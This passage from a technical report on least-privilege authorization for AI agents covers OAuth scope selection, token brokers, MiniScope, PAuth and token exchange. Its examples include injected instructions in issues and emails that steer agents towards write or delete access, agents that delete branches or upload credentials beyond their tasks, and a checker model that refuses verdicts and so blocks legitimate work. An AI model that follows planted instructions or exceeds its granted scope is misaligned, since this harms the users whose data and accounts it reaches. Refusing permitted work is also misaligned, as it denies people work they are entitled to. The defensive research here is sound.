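| Delete a message permanently | No | No | No | Yes |

Services can make the map easier to use. ModelsLab, which offers access to AI models, publishes a file that lists the scope each account-management operation requires, so a client can calculate the scopes for a workflow before it logs in. But to keep older software working, a login request with no list of scopes produces a token with every permission. If a broker calculates an empty grant, it should issue no token, because leaving out the empty list would give access to the whole account.

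### Rounding to the scopes a service offers

After intersecting the operations, the broker has to turn the result back into scopes, and the service may not offer scopes that match it exactly. Suppose a user asks an agent to read new messages and draft replies, which the user will check and send. In the Gmail table, "gmail.readonly" doesn't permit creating drafts, and every scope that does also permits sending.

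One option is to grant less than the task needs. With "gmail.readonly", the agent can read the messages and suggest replies in the chat, which the user can paste into Gmail. This is safe but less convenient, and for some tasks there would be no point in using the agent.

The other option is to grant more than the agent needs and filter its calls. Of the four scopes, the smallest sufficient choice is "gmail.readonly" together with "gmail.compose". This pair permits reading, drafting and sending, while "gmail.modify" also permits labelling and trashing. A proxy would hold the token and block attempts to send, which a broker that only issues tokens can't do.

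The filter has to cover every way of sending an email. Gmail has one operation for sending a new message and another for sending an existing draft, so a rule against only the first would let the agent create a draft and then send it. Google's file also lists three addresses for sending a draft, two of them for uploads. It is safer to permit only the calls the task needs than to try to list every forbidden call.

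A policy can also set narrower limits than a service's tokens can express. In Hartman's draft, for example, an administrator can limit an agent to writing in a single channel of the chat service Slack. If Slack offered no token that narrow, a proxy would have to enforce the limit.

The developer's grant may also have to be rounded up to a scope the service offers. If the only read-only scope covers the whole repository, the agent will also be able to read the code, which it doesn't need for the summary. This matters little for a public project, but for a private one the broker would have to decide whether the convenience of a direct token is worth exposing the code.

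### Grants with no single smallest choice

In the Gmail example, the broker could tell that one sufficient grant was smaller than another. To define "smaller" generally, let F be a grant, meaning a set of scopes, and let A(F) be its footprint, meaning all the operations it lets its holder perform. Grant F is no larger than grant G if every operation in F's footprint is also in G's:

A(F) ⊆ A(G)

The number of scopes doesn't matter. The two-scope Gmail grant has a smaller footprint on the six listed operations than "gmail.modify" alone.

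A grant is sufficient if its footprint contains every operation the task needs, and minimal if no other sufficient grant has a strictly smaller footprint. A task can have several minimal grants, because two sufficient grants can each permit something the other doesn't, and then neither is smaller.

In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) checked how often this happens in the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. The Google data covers 517 APIs and 23,852 methods (operations that a program can call). The Microsoft data covers Graph, the company's interface to services such as Teams and the staff directory. Microsoft links Graph's 919 permissions to 22,305 entries for endpoints (addresses that accept requests). Xu separately analysed Graph's three authorisation modes, in which an application acts for a work user, for a personal user, or on its own.

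The tables don't contain tasks, so Xu generated tasks from the way each company groups its operations. A Google task was all the methods for one kind of resource, if there were between 2 and 25. A Graph task was a group of 2 to 12 endpoints whose addresses began with the same two parts. For each task, a program that used no language model listed the permissions that would allow each operation, then found every minimal combination that covered all the operations.

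Depending on the mode, 29.8% to 33.3% of Graph tasks had no unique smallest grant. The highest rate comes from only 24 tasks, but the rates in the two main modes were 29.8% of 493 tasks and 30.7% of 450. The rate for Google's resource tasks was 3.2%. Xu attributes the difference to Google's finer scopes within each service.

In one of the Google cases, an agent that needs to read a project's metadata in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, can use either of two minimal grants.

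| Scope | Methods permitted | State-changing methods, by Xu's count | Other methods | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bigquery | 286 | 144 | 142 | 10 |
| cloud-platform.read-only | 565 | 61 | 504 | 27 |

The "bigquery" scope permits about half as many methods but includes the power to change data in BigQuery. The "cloud-platform.read-only" scope permits fewer changes but reaches at least 17 services that the other doesn't. Neither footprint contains the other, so the definition of "smaller" can't choose between them. (Xu infers state changes mostly from the type of web request, so the 61 may include methods that only read. A read-only label is also no guarantee that nothing changes.)

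The better choice depends on which harm the company most wants to avoid. If a planted note takes control of an agent with the "bigquery" scope, the agent might alter or destroy tables. With the read-only scope, it would be much less able to do that damage, but it could read information from 27 services and perhaps leak it. A company whose billing relies on its BigQuery tables might prefer the read-only scope, while one with confidential files elsewhere in Google's cloud might prefer "bigquery". Granting both would be worse than granting either one, because the agent would have all the access that the two scopes allow.

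Minimal grants for the same task can differ by much more than this. For editing a message in a Teams channel, one minimal grant allows 6 operations and another allows 265. For managing projects in Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, the figures are 248 and 12,247. A broker that stopped at the first minimal grant it found could therefore follow the definition exactly and still allow many more operations than another minimal grant would.

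Google or Microsoft could remove these ties by adding scopes. If two footprints each cover a task, their overlap covers it too, so a scope limited to the overlap would be smaller than both. Xu doubts that vendors would want to offer every such scope, since some would span services that the catalogue keeps separate. A proxy can produce the same effect by holding either token and letting through only the calls the task needs. The choice of token would then matter only if the proxy's filter failed.

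### Why one privilege score is not enough

A broker could try to avoid the problem by giving every scope a privilege score and choosing the grant with the lowest score, but Microsoft's existing ratings often produce ties. Microsoft rates almost every Graph permission from 1 to 4. Xu used these ratings to compare pairs of minimal grants for the same task, scoring each grant by its highest-rated permission. In the two main modes, 67.4% and 74.4% of the pairs tied.

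Some permissions with the same rating differ greatly in how many endpoints they reach. An application that lists and creates OAuth permission grants can use a directory-wide permission that reaches 355 endpoints or a specialised one that reaches 11. Microsoft rates both at level 4, so a broker that relied on the rating would have no reason to choose the narrower one.

However, the rating also tied about 61% of pairs in which one footprint clearly contained the other. When Xu counted each distinct pair only once, the rate of ties was about the same for both kinds of pair. The study is therefore good evidence that a four-level score discards too much information, but weak evidence that the problem is worse when neither grant is smaller.

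A finer score wouldn't fully solve the problem, because it would still have to give more weight to one kind of risk. Xu compared the minimal grants on four measures: the number of operations, the number that change state, the number of services reached, and whether the grant includes administrative functions. For 28.7% of the Google pairs, and for 15.7% and 23.4% of the pairs in the two main Graph modes, at least two measures gave opposite rankings. BigQuery is one of these cases. Scoring it with a single number requires deciding whether changing data is worse than reading more of it, and the person who approves the grant never sees that decision.

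Benchmarks that test whether agents request too much permission have mostly avoided such cases. Xu notes that FORTIS, which ranks tools on a five-level ladder, has a single correct minimum for each task by design, and that ToolPrivBench excludes examples where the difference in privilege is ambiguous. A good score on either benchmark therefore doesn't indicate how a model would choose between the two BigQuery scopes.

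### How six models chose

Xu tested six frontier models from six vendors on this kind of choice. In the first experiment, each model saw a task and all its minimal grants and picked one. When the models saw only the names of the permissions, they picked the narrowest grant, the one permitting the fewest operations, 54.6% of the time and the one permitting the most 20.6% of the time. Telling them how many operations each grant permitted raised the first figure to 79.9%. Three of the models then picked the narrowest grant almost every time, while the other three did so in 53.1–76.5% of decisions.

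The second experiment used 285 Graph tasks and mixed the minimal grants with strictly larger ones. The models were told to choose the grant that gave the least additional authority. Over 1,708 decisions, they chose a minimal grant 99.0% of the time, but they chose the one with the fewest operations 74.1% of the time and one that was smallest on all four measures 66.7% of the time.

A score below 100% on the last measure doesn't always reflect errors, because some tasks have no grant that is smallest on all four risks. But in 22.1% of decisions, another available grant was at least as small on all four and smaller on at least one, so no trade-off between the risks would justify the choice. Nearly all of the grants chosen in these cases were still minimal, because the better grant had lower counts but also permitted some operation that the chosen one didn't.

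These were choices from a prepared list, but an agent in use has to write its own request, so the results don't show how often agents ask for too much. They suggest that a broker shouldn't leave the final choice to a model. Ordinary code can count operations, state changes and services from the same tables, discard any grant that another beats in this way, and apply the company's written preference. For the BigQuery task, it would choose "cloud-platform.read-only" if the rule is to minimise state changes first, or "bigquery" if the rule is to minimise services first. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, which makes sense for unusual requests but would be tiring for routine ones.

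Xu's percentages describe generated tasks and may not match what agents do in practice. A group of related endpoints can mix reading, creating and deleting, while the developer's agent only has to read. The Google result doesn't seem very sensitive to how tasks are put together, because tasks made from two, three or five randomly chosen methods gave rates of 3.4–4.0%. Xu didn't run this check on Graph, so its rate of about 30% is a less certain guide to real work. The tables also omit limits on particular resources, such as a single folder. According to Xu, including such limits can only add cases in which neither grant is smaller.

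A broker may also have to choose grants repeatedly as an agent makes step-up requests during a long task. Xu simulated 23,448 such workflows, each with two to eight methods from a single Google API. Choosing the narrowest minimal grant at every step gave the smallest total grant in 98.8–99.5% of workflows. Always choosing the widest minimal grant gave a larger total in 5.5% of them. At least on Google's services, a broker can decide one step at a time without granting much excess access.

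All these calculations take the agent's plan as given. Zhou and Zhang distinguish reducing the permissions for a fixed plan from choosing a less intrusive plan. If the developer's agent plans to send the issues to an outside summarising service, a broker can limit the request to what that plan needs and still permit a disclosure that the task doesn't require. To prevent the disclosure, the broker would have to refuse that part of the request and leave the agent to find another way to write the summary.

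## How the broker learns what the task needs

A broker compares four sets of permissions and can look up three of them. The agent's software sends the request, an administrator sets the ceiling, and the company's directory or the service itself records the user's rights. The broker can't look up the fourth set, the permissions the task needs, because no table lists the operations that "summarise the open issues" requires. The agent could supply the list, since it is about to do the work, but it may already be following instructions from a planted note.

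The broker's other sources differ in how much a manipulated agent can affect them. The agent can't change a policy that an administrator wrote months ago, but that policy contains nothing about today's task. A person usually knows the task but may see only what the agent sends. A model can read the user's request, provided the request arrives by a route the agent doesn't control. The task can also be stated precisely enough for a program to check each call against it.

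### Fixed policy and the agent's reasons

The simplest broker ignores the task. The decision point in Hartman's draft, for example, relies on written policy and the agent's past behaviour. It automatically approves low-risk requests that pass these checks, which Hartman expects to take less than 10 milliseconds.

The agent's stated reason, such as "Post weekly standup summary" in the draft's sample request, must not count towards approval. Hartman keeps it only so investigators can reconstruct events after an incident.

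This rule protects against a misled agent, though it may mean discounting the only description of the task that the broker receives. Suppose the planted note has misled the developer's agent. The agent requests write access and explains that it has to close duplicates before it can write an accurate summary. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from the same compromised process as the request, so it is no evidence that the developer wants anything closed.

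Anthropic follows a similar rule in Claude Code, where a model can approve the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Doolpa's *Anthropic Launches Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026), the approving model doesn't see the agent's reasoning, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

A fixed policy is hard to manipulate because it takes little into account. But if it lets the developer's agent label issues, the agent can get that permission even during a task that only requires reading. The check on past behaviour catches this only if labelling is unusual for that agent.

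### Asking a person

Hartman sends riskier requests to people. For a moderate risk, the approver gets a notification, and the broker denies the request if nobody answers within a set time (five minutes by default). For a destructive or administrative action, the approver must also pass a second check, such as a hardware security key. In a company, these requests should go to the agent's owner or the team responsible for the service, who know what the agent is for.

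Whatever the agent says, the developer knows that a summary doesn't involve closing anything. But the agent can still influence what the developer sees. In Hartman's draft, the approver sees the agent's identity, the action, the scope and the justification. The decision point has to ignore that justification, but a human approver may be busy and inclined to believe it. It would be safer to show the user's original instruction next to the requested action, and to label the justification clearly as the agent's own.

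People also stop reading prompts that come too often. Hartman's countermeasures include limits on how many requests an agent can make, forced pauses after a run of approvals, and occasional test requests to check that the approver is paying attention.

### Solving for scopes from the agent's plan

A broker can ask people less often if it first works out exactly which permissions to ask about. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a broker that does this with ordinary code. The agent submits its plan as a set of tool calls, a solver finds the least permissive set of scopes that covers them, and the user approves any scope the agent doesn't already have.

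MiniScope first builds a hierarchy of scopes from each service's published list of which scopes permit each method. It places one scope below another if the second permits every method that the first does. Scope names don't reliably show this order. In Google Calendar, "events.readonly" sounds broader than "events.public.readonly" but permits fewer methods, so MiniScope ranks it lower.

That example also shows that ranking scopes by the methods they permit doesn't account for whose data those methods reach. The "public" scope applies only to public events, so it may reveal much less than the scope below it.

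Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately wouldn't always give the smallest total, because one call may be possible under several unrelated scopes. This is true of 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods. MiniScope therefore treats the choice as an integer program, a type of optimisation problem in which the unknowns are whole numbers. For each scope v, let x(v) be 1 if the broker grants it and 0 if not. The solver then has to

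minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), summed over all scopes v

while ensuring, for every call in the plan, that

Σ x(v) ≥ 1, summed over the scopes v that permit that call

The second line requires at least one granted scope to cover each call. Zhu and colleagues weight each scope by the number of methods it permits, though a developer can substitute another measure. If the user has already granted some scopes, the solver fixes their x(v) at 1 and looks for the additional scopes with the lowest total weight.

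Consider the earlier Gmail task of reading messages and drafting replies. Counting only the six operations in the Gmail table, "gmail.readonly" costs 1, "gmail.compose" costs 2, "gmail.modify" costs 5 and full mailbox access costs 6. The plan gives two constraints:

- reading: x(readonly) + x(modify) + x(full) ≥ 1
- drafting: x(compose) + x(modify) + x(full) ≥ 1

Granting "gmail.readonly" and "gmail.compose" satisfies both at a cost of 3, while "gmail.modify" alone would cost 5, so the solver picks the pair.

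Adding up the number of operations each scope permits can make the solver choose broader permissions than necessary when scopes overlap. If two scopes permit four operations each and share three, together they permit five. The formula counts eight, so the solver would instead choose a single scope that permits seven. The solver also uses the count to decide cases that have no single smallest answer, without reporting that it has done so. For Xu's BigQuery task, it would select the scope with fewer methods, even though that scope has more power to change data.

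Once the solver has an answer, MiniScope shows the user the service's own description of each new scope and offers four options: always allow, allow once, allow for this session, or don't allow. MiniScope then acts as a proxy and forwards only the calls that the granted scopes cover.

The plan comes from an agent that MiniScope doesn't trust. Zhu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to reply to an email about an event. The agent first plans to list and read messages, and the user grants read-only access. But the email contains an instruction to delete it after replying and to add that step to the plan. The agent adds the step, and the solver correctly calculates that sending and deleting require full access to Gmail. The user sees a prompt for permission to delete messages, which the task doesn't require, and refuses.

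So the solver finds the right scopes for whatever plan it receives, including an attacker's, and the user has to notice that the plan is wrong. If the user had chosen "always allow" for full access a week earlier, no prompt would have appeared. The user also wouldn't have seen a prompt if the email had contained an instruction to send the agent's reply to a different address, since that needs only the permission to send. Zhu and colleagues say that MiniScope offers no guarantee against changes to the plan that stay within the granted scopes.

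### Testing MiniScope on ten applications

Zhu and colleagues tested the system on ten widely used applications for email, calendars, file storage, messaging, notes and video calls, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. A language model wrote the user requests, because real ones are private. Some requests needed a single method, others needed several methods in one application, and the hardest involved a group of three applications.

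The researchers also gave five language models the same plans and permission tables and told them to choose the least privilege. Three proprietary models (GPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) reached the solver's optimum 70–83% of the time, and two open models did so 20–34% of the time. When the proprietary models missed, they mostly granted too much. On requests across several applications, Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices permitted 1.47 times as many methods as the solver's, and GPT 5's permitted 1.12 times as many.

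No model could beat the solver in this comparison, because the solver's answer defined the optimum. Newer models would probably come closer to it. The models also started from a finished plan, so the test measured how well they searched a permission table and provides little evidence about whether they could tell what a task needs. It does support using code for the search, which is faster and gives the same answer every time.

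The solver also helped check existing products. Of nine connectors that linked ChatGPT or Claude to outside services, six requested more permissions than their tools required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions for 50 methods when it needed only 32. The extra methods could modify and delete emails, although the interface advertised only reading.

MiniScope adds little delay. The overhead is 1–6% according to the paper's abstract, 1–7% according to its introduction, and 2.7–6.5% when calculated from the measured times. For the hardest requests, the total time rose from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds, compared with 20.5 seconds when GPT 5 replaced the solver. These figures exclude the time users spend answering prompts, which may well add more delay.

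To estimate how often users would see a prompt, the researchers simulated three months of Gmail requests with several types of user. Between 18% and 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on the type of user. A simulated user who chose "always allow" every time stopped seeing prompts after the first few requests, but by then the agent held every permission it was likely to request. A language model playing a security-conscious user had to confirm a quarter as often as it would have if MiniScope had asked about each method separately. Nobody has shown that real people would respond as these simulated users did.

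### Matching scopes to the user's request

A broker can get the task from the user instead of relying on the agent's plan. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) puts a trusted proxy in front of the agent. The proxy captures the user's prompt and passes it to both the agent and the authorization server. The agent's later scope requests also go through the proxy, and the server compares them with the prompt.

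In one example, a user wants a list of the search services in a company's cloud account. The agent requests permission to list search services and permission to list the company's subscriptions. An ordinary authorization server would grant both if its rules allow this agent to have them. The broker should determine that the task doesn't require the second permission and grant only the first.

The Cisco researchers tried two ways to make the comparison. In the embedding matcher, a language model writes a description of the ideal tool for the task. A second model turns this description and those of all the available tools into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. The matcher approves the requested tool only if it is the closest to the ideal one and within a set threshold. In the simpler reasoning matcher, a language model reads the task and the requested tool's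 name and description, then judges whether the tool is suitable.

To test them, the researchers built a dataset called ASTRA from 12 public MCP servers with 352 tools. They drew one, two or three tools from a server at random and had GPT-4o write tasks that needed those tools but didn't name them. For each task, they simulated correct and incorrect requests. Of the incorrect requests, 80% were for another tool on the same server, and the rest were for a tool from an unrelated server. They ran the same test on tasks from Toucan, a public dataset.

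The table shows how often requested tools were wrongly approved and how often they were wrongly refused. The wrong-approval rates are calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming equal numbers of correct and incorrect requests. This assumption is consistent with the published accuracy.

| Matcher | Tools the task needs | Needed tools refused (ASTRA) | Needed tools refused (Toucan) | Unneeded tools approved (ASTRA) | Unneeded tools approved (Toucan) |
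|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 45% | 22% | about 1% | about 7% |
| Reasoning | 1 | 1% | 0% | about 7% | about 19% |
| Reasoning | 2 | 18% | 12% | about 10% | about 23% |
| Reasoning | 3 | 43% | 14% | about 13% | about 22% |

The embedding matcher rarely approves a wrong tool, but it refuses many right ones and can't handle tasks that need more than one. The reasoning matcher is nearly perfect at recognising the right tool when a task needs only one, but it gets worse as tasks need more tools. Errors also accumulate within a task. If the matcher approves each of three needed tools 57% of the time, and the decisions are independent, it will approve all three less than a fifth of the time. El Helou and colleagues found a cumulative false negative rate of 0.78 for ASTRA's three-tool tasks.

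What the broker can learn depends largely on how the user phrases the request. El Helou and colleagues attribute the better three-tool result on Toucan to its prompts, which often read like a list of actions, each pointing to one tool. ASTRA's tasks leave more to infer, as many real requests do, but its random combinations of tools also produce tasks that people might never set.

Nobody appears to have repeated the ASTRA test with newer models. The closest later experiment, by Noyan, compared two classifiers on 100 office tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, granted at least one unneeded permission on 42% of tasks and withheld a needed one on 11%. RoBERTa-large, a much smaller text classifier that Noyan trained on 500 other tasks, granted an unneeded permission on 23% and withheld a needed one on 21%. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable classifier should withhold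 a needed permission on fewer than 10% of tasks and have an average precision of at least 0.90. Neither classifier met both conditions at any setting.

Some of those errors came from the permissions rather than the classifiers. A quarter of RoBERTa's excess grants involved a single permission to read databases, which covered both harmless and sensitive data. When Noyan simulated replacing the classifier's judgment about sending external emails with a fixed list of rules, the share of tasks with a missing permission fell from 21% to 18%.

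Finer permissions don't make it easy to judge what a task needs. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* has models specify read, write and execute permissions for individual files in 120 terminal tasks. Frontier models both withheld necessary access and granted unnecessary access, according to a summary in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026).

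Capturing the prompt at a proxy stops the agent from rewriting the task, but outside text can still reach the matcher. Users paste emails and web pages into their prompts, and the reasoning matcher also reads tool descriptions, which MCP server operators write. Noyan warns that a classifier "will faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description". The developer's planted note would reach the matcher this way only if the developer pasted the issue containing it into the request, because the agent otherwise reads that issue after the prompt is captured.

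### Limits that the user never stated

Models already make decisions like these in coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier that checks tool calls in place of the user, looking for any that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It approves or blocks single actions rather than choosing scopes, but it also has to judge what the user's request permits. The incidents that Anthropic says led to it include one in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, and another in which an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster.

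*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* reports that Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 overeager actions like these. In a later independent test, described in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches. The products' checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the actions that went beyond the task.

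Switching to a stronger model from the same vendor didn't solve the problem. When the researchers resubmitted the same actions, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to give a verdict whenever a case reached the checker's second stage, and the product treats a refusal as a block. With that model, the checker also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in a separate set of tasks, up from 23.

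Missing information was the main cause of the out-of-scope actions. Of the 143 actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. In one task, for example, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose files, and the benchmark permits deleting only the user's own. A better model can't apply a rule it has never received, though it could notice the gap and ask.

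The researchers then added a sentence to each request, naming the permitted environment, owner and, in most cases, software component. The table compares the checkers' decisions on the same recorded actions before and after this addition. The rates in the first column differ slightly from those in the original run because the checkers judged the actions again. The out-of-scope rates cover only actions that broke an unstated limit.

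| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Out-of-scope actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, although a stricter checker normally blocks more legitimate work. The agents also improved, and none attempted anything out of scope when they reran the 128 tasks with the limits stated. But Yang and colleagues derived the added sentences from the benchmark's answers, so the experiment shows how well checkers follow a complete rule, which somebody still has to write for each real task.

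### Whether a model should decide

The argument for letting a model estimate what a task needs is that fixed rules can't anticipate every task. Someone who asks an agent for an unusual report on a Friday evening, for example, can't wait for an administrator to write a policy for it. Even Zhu and colleagues, who keep language models out of their solver, accept that predefined policies take expertise to write and often fail to adapt. Noyan's classifier removed far more unneeded permissions than department ceilings did.

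Zhu and colleagues object that a model can't guarantee least privilege, even when told to apply it, because it can misread the task or follow text that an attacker planted. The error rates for ASTRA and the coding checkers support this objection, at least for requests that leave out many details.

How much an error matters depends on what else limits the grant. If the broker intersects all four sets, even an attacker with full control of the estimate gets no more than the other three allow. But if a checker approves commands for an agent that has all of its user's rights, one wrong approval can expose anything the user can reach. It is therefore reasonable to use a model to narrow a grant, but not to replace the ceiling. The model will still sometimes remove an operation that the task needs, so the agent must have a way to ask for more permissions.

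### Authorising an operation with its values

Even a perfect choice of scopes would give the agent too much permission for some tasks. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an operator, such as "transfer", from an operation, which also includes the values, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". When a user tells an agent to make that payment, a bank using ordinary OAuth scopes can only check whether the agent may make transfers, so the same token would also let the agent send $5,000 to somebody else.

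A scope could include a payment's amount and recipient, but sometimes nobody knows the amount when the user approves the task. Suppose the user says, "If my Citi credit card balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account." The payment depends on a balance that Citi hasn't yet supplied.

In the researchers' system, PAuth, each bank works out for itself which calls the task implies. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't alter it, and both banks receive a copy. A language model at Chase translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Ordinary code then extracts the part of the program that determines the transfer, called a slice. Here, the slice permits a payment to Citi of one quarter of the balance that Citi reports, provided the balance is over $1,000.

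The agent then asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns the figure, $1,200, in a signed record called an envelope, which also identifies the call that produced it. The agent sends this envelope to Chase with a request to pay $300. Chase verifies Citi's signature, confirms that the balance is over $1,000, divides it by four and makes the payment. If a planted instruction led the agent to request $301 or name another recipient, the call wouldn't match the slice, and Chase would ask the user about that exact payment.

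Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, Slack, travel, office work and shopping. They also made 634 calls that departed from the tasks by changing a value, using an unrelated tool or skipping a condition. PAuth let all 100 tasks run without interruption and stopped each of the 634 calls to ask the user about it.

PAuth got its perfect score on legitimate tasks after the researchers had rewritten them to be complete. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 ran without interruption. The other 29 were vague about something, such as which Slack channels were "necessary" for a new colleague, so PAuth asked the user. Asking is the right response to a vague request, but it means that people who write less precisely will be interrupted more often. The bad calls also tested the checking code more than the translation. If the model at Chase misread a task, it could produce a wrong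 rule, though that rule would usually block a legitimate payment and would rarely match an attacker's.

A manipulated agent may have some influence before the user signs the task, but it has little afterward. If a request refers to an address in a file, PAuth lets the agent look up the address, write it into the task with highlighting and return the text for the user to sign. An agent that has read a malicious file could insert the wrong address. Sharma and colleagues assume that the user carefully reviews every task, and that assumption matters most here. The translating model also reads descriptions of the tools on all the connected servers, so a hostile server might try to influence the model through those descriptions.

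PAuth suits payments better than work that requires judgment. If the developer told the agent to label each issue by severity, the labels would come from a language model, and no server could calculate them in advance. PAuth marks such values as unpredictable and prompts the user to approve every call that contains one. A broker that simply granted permission to label issues would be less precise but much more practical for a repository with 200 issues.

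Adoption is another obstacle because each service has to run a language model, see the full text of the task and pay for the translation. In the tests, translation cost $0.002 to $0.038 per task. For less sensitive websites, Sharma and colleagues suggest a trusted proxy that makes the same checks and holds the OAuth token, which amounts to a token broker.

### Recording the task that a person approved

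*Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026), an Internet-Draft that expires in January 2027, is a less ambitious proposal that stays within OAuth. It records the approved task as a "Mission". The agent's software submits a structured description with a goal, a list of resources, an expiry date and optional constraints. In the draft's example, the agent's task is to reconcile a quarter's invoices and post adjustments under $500.

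The authorization server treats the description as untrusted. It works out the specific permissions, which in the example are reading invoices from that quarter and writing journal entries up to $500. A person then approves those permissions, and the server records the task and the permissions with a cryptographic hash of each to reveal later changes. Every token for the task must stay within the approved set, and the server stops issuing tokens once the Mission expires or someone revokes it.

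The server can derive the permissions from the free text of the goal, with a model's help if necessary, but McGuinness calls this the "most semantically fraught option". The draft's preferred option is for the software to propose specific permissions along with the goal, which the server then cuts down according to its policy. Given the same proposal and policy version, the server must reach the same result, so an auditor can repeat the calculation.

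The draft doesn't cover how the software turns the user's instruction into a goal. A manipulated agent could therefore submit a false goal, and the approver would have to notice that the permissions don't fit the original request. Under the draft, though, the goal and constraints can restrict the permissions that the server derives but never extend them beyond the listed resources and the server's policy. Hartman's ban on considering justifications could likewise make an exception for statements that narrow permissions. If the developer's agent says it only needs to read, a broker can safely grant less.

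## How the reduced grant becomes a credential

Once the broker has decided that the developer's agent may only read issues, it needs a credential that makes the repository's server enforce that decision. Token exchange is the most general way to get one. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines the request and the reply, but each authorization server's policy determines how much narrower the new token should be.

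### One exchange, field by field

Suppose again that the repository is on the company's own servers and that the company's authorization server acts as the broker. The developer has signed in, and the agent has a token of its own that identifies it. The agent's software sends the authorization server these fields:

| Field | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| grant_type | The identifier for token exchange | Distinguishes the request from an ordinary login |
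| subject_token | The developer's token | Identifies the person the agent is working for |
| actor_token | The agent's token | Identifies the program that will use the new token |
| audience | company-repository | Names the service the new token is for |
| scope | issues:read issues:write | Lists the permissions requested |

Two more fields give the types of the two tokens. The software should also authenticate itself, because otherwise anyone who stole a token could trade it for others.

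The server validates both tokens. The developer's token may contain a "may_act" claim (a claim is a statement inside a token) that lists who is allowed to act for the developer, and the server can check that the agent is on the list. It then compares the request with the ceiling, the developer's rights and the task's needs. Only reading passes all the tests, so the server creates a token with these claims and signs it:

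```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "developer",
  "aud": "company-repository",
  "scope": "issues:read",
  "exp": 1796472300,
  "act": { "sub": "issue-agent" }
}
```

The first claim identifies the issuer. The "exp" value is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 12:05 UTC on 5 December 2026. The token lasts five minutes if the server issued it at noon. The "act" claim identifies the agent as the party acting on the developer's behalf. If the software had sent no actor token, the new token would have identified only the developer, and the repository's logs would not have distinguished the agent's requests from the developer's.

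The procedure does not by itself make the new token narrower than the old one. In both worked examples in the standard's appendix, the two tokens have the same scopes.

The exchange also leaves the developer's original token valid. If the agent could present that token directly to the repository, the read-only token would not restrict it. In the appendix examples, the original token is addressed only to the authorization server, so other services should reject it. Keeping it where the agent can't read it is safer still. The two tokens have no lasting link, so revoking the developer's token doesn't automatically revoke the agent's.

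A request that names several services can also cover more access than it appears to. If the agent's software lists the repository and a chat service, and requests one scope for reading and another for writing, the request covers both scopes at both services. To allow only reading at one and only writing at the other, the broker should carry out two exchanges.

### Stating the scope that was issued

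The OAuth standard allows a server to grant less than the agent requested. Under section 3.3, the server may "fully or partially ignore" the requested scope because of its own policy or the user's instructions (Hardt). If the issued scope differs from the requested one, the server must state it in its reply. The same rule applies to token exchange. In the example, the reply therefore contains the new token, its lifetime of 300 seconds and the scope "issues:read".

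The agent's software can check that field to detect that it has no write permission before it tries to write anything. Software that ignores the field will detect the missing permission only when the repository rejects a call. The server doesn't have to give a reason for leaving a scope out.

*Checkboxes*, a chapter in an online guide to OAuth, calls partial grants "seemingly an underused feature". It contrasts them with Twitter's early system, in which an app's developer chose either read-only or read-write access. A user who didn't want the app to post could only reject the whole request.

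A refresh token can undo a downgrade. It lets software obtain new access tokens without another login, and it normally covers everything the user originally approved. A contributor to the OAuth working group's mailing list explains in *Evaluation of Scope Management in Refresh Token Behavior* that this remains true even if the server issues an access token with a narrower scope. If a developer approved read and write access and the broker reduced the agent's token to read-only, an agent that also received the refresh token could later request the full scope, and only a new policy check would stop it. Jones and colleagues expect servers not to issue refresh tokens in most exchanges. A broker that needs one should not pass it to the agent.

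### What existing services can restrict

Outside services often have their own ways to issue narrower credentials, and these differ a lot in how finely they can divide access.

Amazon's session policies are the most expressive of the common ones. They can list individual operations and resources and add conditions, such as the network address a call comes from. A broker could use one to limit an agent to fetching files from one folder of one storage area, but it can't limit how many files the agent fetches, and the credentials last at least 15 minutes. A session policy normally only removes permissions, but it doesn't limit access that the storage area's own policy grants to that particular session by name.

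Google's Credential Access Boundaries use a token exchange with an extra field. The broker sends a token and up to ten rules. Each rule sets a storage area, the most the new token may do there and, optionally, the beginning of the file names it may reach. The new token can't expire later than the old one. The main limitation is that the boundaries apply only to Cloud Storage, Google's file-storage service, so a broker couldn't use them to trim either of the two minimal grants for the BigQuery task in Xu's study.

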